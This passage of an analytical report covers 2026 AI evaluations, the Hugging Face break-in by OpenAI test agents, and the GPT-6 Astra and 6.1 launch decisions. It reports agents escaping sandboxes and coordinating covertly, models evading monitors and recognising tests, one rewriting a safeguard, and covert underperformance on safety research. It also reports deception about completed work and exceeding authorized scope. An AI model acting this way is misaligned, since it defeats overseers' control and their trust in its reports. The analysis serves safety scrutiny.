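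### Credibility without the power to stop anything

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) thinks the comparison fails in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. A bank examiner has a government's authority, while Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

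Staff also move between the two organizations. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a move from Anthropic to METR by arguing that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety. A former employee knows where to look for problems, and one who left for this reason is unlikely to review the company leniently. But they may also share the company's assumptions about which risks are worth examining.

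METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate" while the company still held a veto over the review. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, supported the sign-off without reading the reports, whereas METR read Anthropic's closely enough to find faults that the public could not have found. Gyges has a stronger case about power, since no rule would have obliged Anthropic to stop using a model if METR had called the risk high. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, a change Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility.

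*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different worry, which giving METR more authority would not resolve. Cotra doubts that anyone can yet "verify" or "audit" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could check, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. METR has to rely largely on its own judgment, whereas an accountant can apply rules that other accountants accept. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly told TechCrunch that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

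Outside review has some force even without a veto, because employees, customers and governments can act on what reviewers publish. So far, though, the incidents of 2026 seem to have led to more changes than the reviews have. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents. Anthropic announced its changes in August, well before METR published its verdict on the risk report.

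METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all five of these reviews, from the 2025 pilot to November 2026. The models' limited abilities gave METR an independent reason to agree, so its agreement does not show that it is lenient. A harder case will come when a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and the evidence about its goals is no better than it was in August. Under the new terms, METR's team could publish its disagreement and Anthropic could not block it, but Anthropic's executives would still decide whether to keep using the model.

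## The Hugging Face incident and the clearing of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic took about seven months to notice that one of its models had gained access to a real computer system in January 2026. OpenAI saw early signs of a more serious incident within about two weeks, but did not act on them in time. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Six weeks after admitting this, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's evidence that the model was safe included a test based on the incident.

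### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access, though the agents could still download software from an internal server. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on that server, and by May 26 they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet.

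In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI set out what its staff saw and did over the following weeks.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The warning did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
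| July 5 | The software server had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual activity on the internal network, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Staff stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

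By July 13, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behavior, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But a team had seen an agent using it in late May, and the June 27 responders had traced their alert to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported the June decision, which was probably the clearest missed chance to stop the test. By July, at least two groups of employees each knew part of what was happening, but the people with the authority to stop it apparently knew none of it.

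OpenAI was also slow to suspect itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in as a possible victim, and worked out three days later that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so the company might soon have made the connection itself. Hugging Face had also missed a warning, because its monitoring detected the attack but did not rate it serious enough to page the on-call team, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

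### A warning treated as a fault in the test

An evaluation produces a score and a record of what the model did to get it. People who need the score tend to see anything odd in the record as a problem with the setup. In early July, OpenAI's staff removed a shared password that the agents had abused, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. This was a good response to a software flaw, but the agents found another way out and were back on the internet by July 8, one day after testing resumed.

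Many of the agents were trying to find the answers online, and the repair had not changed their reasons for doing so. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board.

The June alert would have been one of OpenAI's most important safety results of the year if staff had treated it as a finding about the models. Agents that were supposed to work alone had cooperated, escaped their restrictions and used the company's server to move through its network. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not yet understood what this implied about containment and alignment.

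The mistake is understandable. Scanning a network is one of the first things a hacker does, so an alert about scanning during a hacking test looks like a sign that the test is working. But the agents were scanning OpenAI's network as well as their assigned targets, which should have stood out.

Missing the warning in May might also have made the models worse. The research model that led the July attack was trained while the message board and internet access existed, and OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorized communication became more common during one of its training runs. The test scores were also suspect because agents that were supposed to work separately had been sharing discoveries.

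Lemieux and Abouzeid compare the seven weeks between the first note and the outage to what safety researchers call an incubation period, in which warnings build up unrecognized before a disaster. They say the pattern fits but don't claim that it explains the incident. NASA's normalization of deviance is a looser match, because the same people at NASA reviewed the damage repeatedly, whereas different people at OpenAI saw different warnings.

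OpenAI's launch process would not have caught the problem because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote, as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Tests of maximum ability are especially risky because evaluators turn off protections to run them.

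The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded differently to its own incident later that July, which mostly involved Claude Mythos 5. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovery. The comparison somewhat favors AISI, because Hugging Face's experience was already public and the hour does not include the time before anyone noticed. But AISI treated the agents' behavior as an emergency as soon as it found it, which OpenAI's on-call staff had not done in June.

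### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26. The technical report said that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said they "should have". In the post, the company blamed weaknesses in how it had escalated warnings, and it promised clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

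Under the most important new rule, staff are expected to pause an activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anyone who wants to continue a test therefore has to show that it is safe. If the rule had existed on June 27 and the alert had counted as severe, the responders would have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

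Pausing by default is sensible. Suppose a needless pause costs $10,000 and letting a real breach continue costs $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above about 1 in 1,000, and staff can rarely establish within half an hour that the chance is lower than that.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It had monitored much of its training and internal coding, but not these evaluations. The company now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at recognizing that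 kind of behavior.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in four weeks

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It stressed that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. But on July 19, another model in Astra's family had used keys that earlier agents left behind to regain administrator control of OpenAI's software server, so there was good reason to ask how Astra would behave.

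On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Further testing settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and also found two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it also built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

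On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on September 3 but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI launched Astra even though it had the highest danger rating in the company's framework. The rating determined which protections OpenAI needed before the launch, as the framework was designed to do. In response to the evaluations, OpenAI added security controls, monitoring and limits on access. The delay was shorter than the announcements might suggest. OpenAI held back its largest training run until August 28, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause probably did little to delay the version released six days later.

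The rating itself has held up well. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, the hardest such test AISI had built. Both models solved it with safeguards off. A company can show that a model has a dangerous ability by having the model use it under controlled conditions, but it is much harder to show that the model will not misuse that ability.

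### The evidence for release

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra launching attacks on its own. To test for the first risk, it used prompts designed to get around the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for cyberattack help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, and OpenAI supplemented refusals with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and with stricter limits for accounts that looked risky.

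For the second danger, OpenAI's main new evidence was a honeypot test, named after the decoys that security teams set for intruders. The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the answer on a nearby server outside the assignment. A model could get this copy only by breaking into the server. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. The launch announcement gave 48% for Sol, probably because the settings differed.

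OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains other encouraging results. OpenAI built two of the tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. In one, after an automated reviewer blocked an action, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, after running into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

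OpenAI also replayed 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into a live product, then tried to use the exception it had created. Based on such comparisons, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date".

According to the same system card, the monitor judged the replayed tasks by reading the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehavior. The monitor may therefore have missed a larger share of Astra's violations. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious violations but only 40% of Astra's, Sol would have committed about 91 and Astra about 85, and nearly all of the apparent improvement would disappear. These detection rates are invented, and the real difference between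 them may be much smaller. But OpenAI cannot fully separate better behavior from misbehavior that is harder to detect.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that he was "deeply worried" by the trend, Transformer reported. He said reading models' reasoning was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had no good substitute.

### Two tests, two opposite rankings

The honeypot test closely resembled the incident. Its problems came from the same benchmark, and one of its decoys was an internal software server with a flaw in how it renewed access credentials. Agents had used the same kind of flaw to take over OpenAI's own software server in June. A good result therefore shows mainly that Astra does not repeat the behavior that embarrassed the company, which OpenAI was right to check.

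OpenAI said that it had not built training exercises to match the test, although its training penalizes cheating in general. It added this explanation to the system card on September 9, six days after the launch, along with a fuller warning that a score of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit. A clean record can also be luck, since a model that attacks in one of every 1,000 such tasks on average has a 74% chance of completing 300 of them without an attack.

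AISI had meanwhile built a different test, which it ran on Astra before the public release, according to its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. AISI gave the model a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. The instructions did not list the internet among the networks in scope, but they did not expressly rule it out.

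Another AI model simulated the computers and people that Astra encountered, so nothing real was at risk. AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers and let it reason for as long as the settings allowed. According to the full results in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs. It sometimes created fake identities to deceive the project's developers, or made harmless contributions first to win their trust.

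| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model could attack | Decoy servers near the assigned target | Outside software projects on a simulated internet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacked in 56% of runs | Tried to deliver malicious code in 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacked in 0% | Tried to deliver malicious code in 29% |

Astra does much better than Sol on one test and much worse on the other. Part of the gap in AISI's test may come from differences in skill. To attack, a model first had to open an account, which required solving puzzles designed to keep out bots, and some runs ended there. A less capable model could have been just as willing to attack but run out of time.

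Clear instructions greatly reduced the attacks. AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often and added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In these scenarios Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs, as a careful employee would, which the older models never did. It always got the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as approval, which a careful employee would not have done.

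OpenAI already knew part of what AISI found. The system card included early results in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with clearer instructions. AISI later made the simulation more realistic, and it may also have counted attacks differently. But the card gave no figure for Sol, Astra's predecessor, so readers could not see that Astra did worse. That comparison became public on September 28, more than three weeks after the launch.

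AISI also based its test on past incidents, including its own July incident, in which agents invented identities to fool a real developer. It chose scenarios likely to provoke bad behavior, so 29% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. Neither test measures safety in general. But if Astra is the most aligned model, it should rank first across different kinds of temptation, and the ranking reversed when a different organization chose the scenarios.

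### Did Astra know it was being tested?

Evaluation awareness could have distorted both results. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so OpenAI's honeypot result could overstate the model's safety. It may also behave worse because its actions seem to have no real consequences, so AISI's result could understate it.

Astra often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which had three days with the model before release, saw this in 50.6% of samples when Astra reasoned at the maximum setting. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo found very little misbehavior but concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing period. Transformer pointed out that the true level of awareness may be higher, because Astra writes down less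 of its reasoning than earlier models.

Awareness in half the runs would not explain a score of zero. Suppose Astra would attack 10% of the time, but recognizes half its tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would still attack in 5% of all tests, or about 15 times in 300. To score zero, it would have to recognize nearly every test. That is possible on ExploitGym, where any capable model can recognize that the problems are artificial. OpenAI's monitor tried to distinguish recognizing this from recognizing that the decoy was a trap. Astra's suspicions were mostly about whether the problems were impossible on purpose. Sol's reasoning sometimes did address the trap, but Sol attacked in most runs anyway, so a model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave well in it.

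The replayed programming tasks are OpenAI's best evidence against the idea that Astra was merely performing for the examiners. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This does not rule out cases where Astra noticed the test but did not write that down. A skeptical online commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, disputes that some of the "better aligned" behavior is good news.

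In AISI's test, Astra sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. Souly and colleagues think noticing them may have driven some of the attacks, but they still find the behavior concerning. Their concern seems right, because a model that breaks the rules whenever it believes it is in a simulation will cause harm when it is wrong. Earlier in 2026, Claude models had attacked real systems after concluding that they were in a simulation.

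Developers could learn more by varying the clues that a scenario is a test. If Astra attacked less often as the simulation became more convincing, AISI's result would be less worrying. OpenAI's result would be less reassuring if Astra began attacking the decoys once a test looked more like ordinary work.

### Quietly doing worse on safety research

On November 4, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that Astra sometimes held back on safety research without telling anyone. Staff had noticed the model giving up on solutions that worked and making up obstacles. On matched programming tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

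The drop coincided with ethical doubts Astra expressed about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. Secretly doing the work badly is worse than refusing, because researchers may conclude that a good idea has failed. The gap grew during training, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

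Testers had looked for something similar before the launch. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research in a simulated AI company. In Apollo's research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Once again, Astra looked better than Sol on one test and worse on another that seemed to measure much the same thing.

One reason may be that these tests looked for misbehavior a reviewer could recognize in a single run. Deliberately poor work can look like an honest mistake, so a gap like this one shows up only when someone compares many runs under two descriptions. The system card had warned that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. By November, OpenAI knew that Astra sometimes did this without being told, and that its monitors mostly missed it.

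### What would show that the launch tests were wrong

OpenAI's launch tests may have been accurate even if the conclusions it drew from them were wrong. Nobody has shown that OpenAI miscounted the honeypot attacks, and the figure of zero may be correct for that test. The broader claim that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorized scope is more doubtful, because AISI found the opposite in its scenarios.

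OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on both the model's alignment and its safeguards. It argued that its classifiers and monitors would stop a harmful action even if the model attempted one. The decision would look wrong if Astra seriously harmed someone or regularly got past these safeguards while they were on. AISI's simulations, which ran with the classifiers off, do not show that, but they do mean that the launch depended more on the safeguards than the honeypot score suggested. The November finding weakens the case for relying on the monitors, because monitors that miss deliberately poor work may miss other subtle misbehavior, although an attack on an outside company would be much easier to spot.

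The replayed tasks offer the fairest check because OpenAI used them to make a forecast. It predicted that Astra would commit about half as many serious violations as Sol in programming work by OpenAI's employees, which the company now monitors. OpenAI could publish both models' rates on comparable tasks and have people read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. If Astra turned out to be no better than Sol, the launch evidence would have been wrong, and arguments about simulations would not excuse the error.

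Such a check is most useful when a company says beforehand which result would make it withdraw or restrict the model. OpenAI later showed that it will act on a bad result when it canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. AISI's worrying results on GPT-6 Astra were partly available before that model's launch, and OpenAI published them next to its own and went ahead with the launch.

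## GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview: launches that evaluations stopped or narrowed

Companies sometimes give up a launch because of an evaluation, which they would hardly ever do if evaluations only built agreement. The best evidence is two cases from 2026. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability. On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results on alignment tests.

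### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. It scrapped the release over safety concerns that its own researchers raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story by Zeff (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The story reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways.

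One problem was deception, as GPT-6.1 was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model went ahead without asking the user's permission, and at times used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) called this a potentially dangerous combination. An honest report at least lets the user find out that a model has overstepped and try to undo the damage.

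Jain gave the company's reasons, but it is less clear who made the decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. In the reported remarks, Jain did not say what the group recommended or whether anyone argued for launching.

The framework's danger levels did not determine whether GPT-6.1 would launch, because they measure what a model can do, and GPT-6.1's faults were in how it tended to behave. OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra at the highest level for cybersecurity. After the sycophantic update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to let behavior problems, including deception, block a launch. Its record on that promise had been mixed, and GPT-6.1 is the clearest case of the company keeping it.

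OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Some evidence suggests that the bar existed beforehand. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident, and that it held models with Astra's hacking ability to "a very high standard for alignment". It also named staying within authorized scope as a particular focus. So GPT-6.1 fell short on something OpenAI had publicly emphasized four weeks earlier, although the post gave no passing score.

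OpenAI clearly didn't choose a lenient passing score afterwards so that GPT-6.1 would pass. The missing score is a bigger problem for the next model, because outsiders won't be able to check whether OpenAI held it to the same standard.

### What the cancellation cost

News of the cancellation broke the day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference in San Francisco, where people expected several announcements, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Jackson thought scrapping a model just before the event would hurt OpenAI, and noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had made the opposite choice with GPT-4o in 2024, when it compressed the testing to keep its launch date.

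OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, though. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only any extra business the new model would have brought. It may not have wasted much work either. The online commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* claimed that GPT-6.1 could be trained largely within a week. OpenAI had a replacement on the market seven weeks later.

Suppose the new model would earn OpenAI 5 units of money more per year than the old one, and releasing a dangerous model would cost the company 100. A seven-week delay then costs about 0.7, so waiting is worthwhile if it removes a 0.7% chance of a dangerous release. OpenAI couldn't know in September how long a replacement would take, but even a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed a 5% chance. Canceling therefore made sense even if the evidence of danger was modest. The decision is weak evidence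 of what OpenAI would do if it had no good model to sell in the meantime.

Jackson reports that OpenAI said it would keep using GPT-6.1's base model to create later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults that had stopped the release. Developers turn a base model into a finished model through further training that shapes how it behaves.

This is reasonable if the faults came from the later training, but it means the cancellation mainly protected customers. The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that a model can do harm without a launch. According to Ray, Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during development as well as after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the protections for models used internally. Jackson complains that outsiders have to take the company's word for how well these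 protections work.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra was cleared

OpenAI continued with part of the 6.1 generation. On October 26 it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of whether that model deceives users and respects warnings. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. SecureBio, which tested the model's biological abilities, received the updated launch candidates only eleven days earlier.

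*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through OpenAI's case for release. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical dangers. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. On most alignment tests, particularly those of long tasks done with tools, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

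| | Honesty about its work, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Staying within its authorization, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse | Worse | OpenAI canceled the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Worse at reporting known obstacles | Probably similar | OpenAI released it |

GPT-6.2 had probably improved on GPT-6.1 in respecting its authorization, but it is much less clear whether it had become more honest. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline omits the baseline model, which was presumably GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's reported explanation of the September cancellation described GPT-6.1's deception but gave no score to compare with this result.

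GPT-6.1 may have been far worse. Telling a user that a test passed when it never ran is more serious than failing to mention a missing file, and the public descriptions fit either. OpenAI may also have been willing to tolerate one fault but not two together. A less flattering possibility is that it accepted in November roughly what it had rejected in September, because a second canceled launch would have been harder to bear. Publishing GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests would largely settle which explanation is right.

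A score that stays the same can become weaker evidence if models get better at recognizing tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Suppose one model misbehaves 10% of the time but recognizes half its tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it misbehaves in 5% of tests. A second model that misbehaves 20% of the time but recognizes three-quarters of its tests will get the same score. Mowshowitz argues for similar reasons that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, and this seems right unless the tests have become correspondingly harder to recognize.

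### Claude Mythos Preview: a narrower release

In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's abilities rather than its behavior. The company cited a leap in hacking skill and gave the model only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in February, so those tests could not have shown a leap, and the evidence had to come from harder tasks.

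In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploiting software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. It was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The review judged the model's practical advantage in finding flaws, a separate skill, to be unclear.

This supports the restriction but makes the defensive program look less valuable. To secure its software, a company mainly needs to find and fix flaws. A working attack helps it decide which fixes are urgent, but is much more useful to a criminal. So a model that is ahead mainly in exploitation would probably help attackers more than defenders if everyone could use it.

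The finding also limits what Anthropic could gain by waiting. If other developers were following the trend, they would match Mythos Preview in about seven months, and restricting it would do little good after that. Anthropic waited about two months before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

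Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model disrupts legitimate users less than refusing them, so the company can use a more sensitive filter. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of harmless ones. It will flag about 200 harmless requests and nine or ten dangerous ones. Refusing everything flagged would leave those 200 harmless requests unanswered, while rerouting would give them somewhat worse answers. The weaker model must be too weak to do serious harm, and the dangerous requests that the filter misses still go to the strong one.

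Anthropic delayed the model's general release and then changed the product, which was a smaller intervention than OpenAI's cancellation. Still, the evaluation kept the model from most users for two months, and that affected who could use it for attacks.

### Publicity, liability, staff or test results

A cynic could say that both companies held back for attention, since a model too dangerous to sell seems impressive and makes its maker look responsible. Jackson expected people to say this about GPT-6.1, and replied that many people working on AI sincerely believe in the dangers and that investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety.

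Publicity is a less plausible motive for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI admitted that GPT-6.1 misled users and exceeded its instructions, which is poor advertising for a company that asks customers to delegate their work to its models. Anthropic reported extraordinary hacking skill in Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the model sound powerful. Epoch AI's review is evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger, but Anthropic may still have welcomed the coverage.

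Fear of liability could explain OpenAI's decision but hardly Anthropic's, because the incidents that made it urgent came to light after April. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) listed the Hugging Face break-in, similar escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta, and 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in British government tests. Jackson adds that OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government medical data, and that the company seemingly waited weeks to tell officials. A company with this record would find it very hard to defend releasing a model that its own tests showed was more likely to overstep.

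Researchers also raised the concerns about GPT-6.1, so pressure from staff may have played some part. But employees also had doubts about GPT-4o and its sycophantic update, and OpenAI released both.

OpenAI's three launch decisions in the autumn of 2026 help separate these explanations a little. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, dropped GPT-6.1 on September 28 and released GPT-6.2 on November 17. Each time, the Hugging Face incident had already happened, the company would have benefited from good publicity, and it employed much the same people. These factors can't easily explain why it dropped only GPT-6.1. The reported test results can explain why it released GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1, which did worse on both measures. They explain less well why it released GPT-6.2 but not GPT-6.1, because of the doubt about GPT-6.2's honesty.

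The summer's incidents probably mattered earlier in the process, when they led OpenAI to raise its alignment thresholds. GPT-6.1 then fell short of the new thresholds. The same scores might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

For Anthropic, there is no such comparison between neighboring models, and the case rests mostly on Epoch AI's finding that the jump was real. The later release of Fable 5 is fairly consistent with a concern about misuse, since Anthropic added protection against the danger it had cited. The release would also be consistent with Anthropic having always planned to launch in June and having used the restricted version to prepare the market.

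### When a bad result settles the argument

A stopped launch can produce agreement just as a successful one can. OpenAI's product plan called for releasing GPT-6.1 in October, and researchers objected. Without test results, somebody would have had to weigh one group's unease against another's schedule, which is roughly what happened with the O-rings at Thiokol and with the sycophantic update. But the researchers had results showing that GPT-6.1 was worse than the model already on sale in two respects that the company had called important. People who wanted to launch could accept this without conceding that the researchers had better judgment in general.

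An evaluation result can both reveal something new about a model and help people reach consensus. Testing showed that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor, which gave people who disagreed a common reason to stop the launch. That agreement is worth having because a less deceptive model would have produced the opposite result. Evaluations can also help people agree to narrow a release. If the evidence shows that the danger comes from one ability, people who want to launch and people who want to wait can both accept a version with that ability restricted.

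Judging a launch only by whether colleagues ended up agreeing would therefore miss the difference between Challenger and GPT-6.1. A canceled launch can also be a mistake, because tests sometimes give false alarms. OpenAI's researchers may have stopped a model that would have done no serious harm, and nobody will find out because OpenAI never released it.

### The employees who doubt that later models can be released

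The agreement over GPT-6.1 covered one model. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a much wider dispute at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

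The sources gave technical reasons. Trial-and-error training rewards models for passing tests, and as models become more capable, they get better at earning the reward by cheating. The most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

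If that is right, evaluations will become less useful for settling disputes as well as for finding dangers. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 could point to a bad score, but an employee who thinks a model is deceiving its testers has to argue against a good one, and the better the model is at deception, the less evidence the employee will have. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in 2025, when the usage figures looked excellent.

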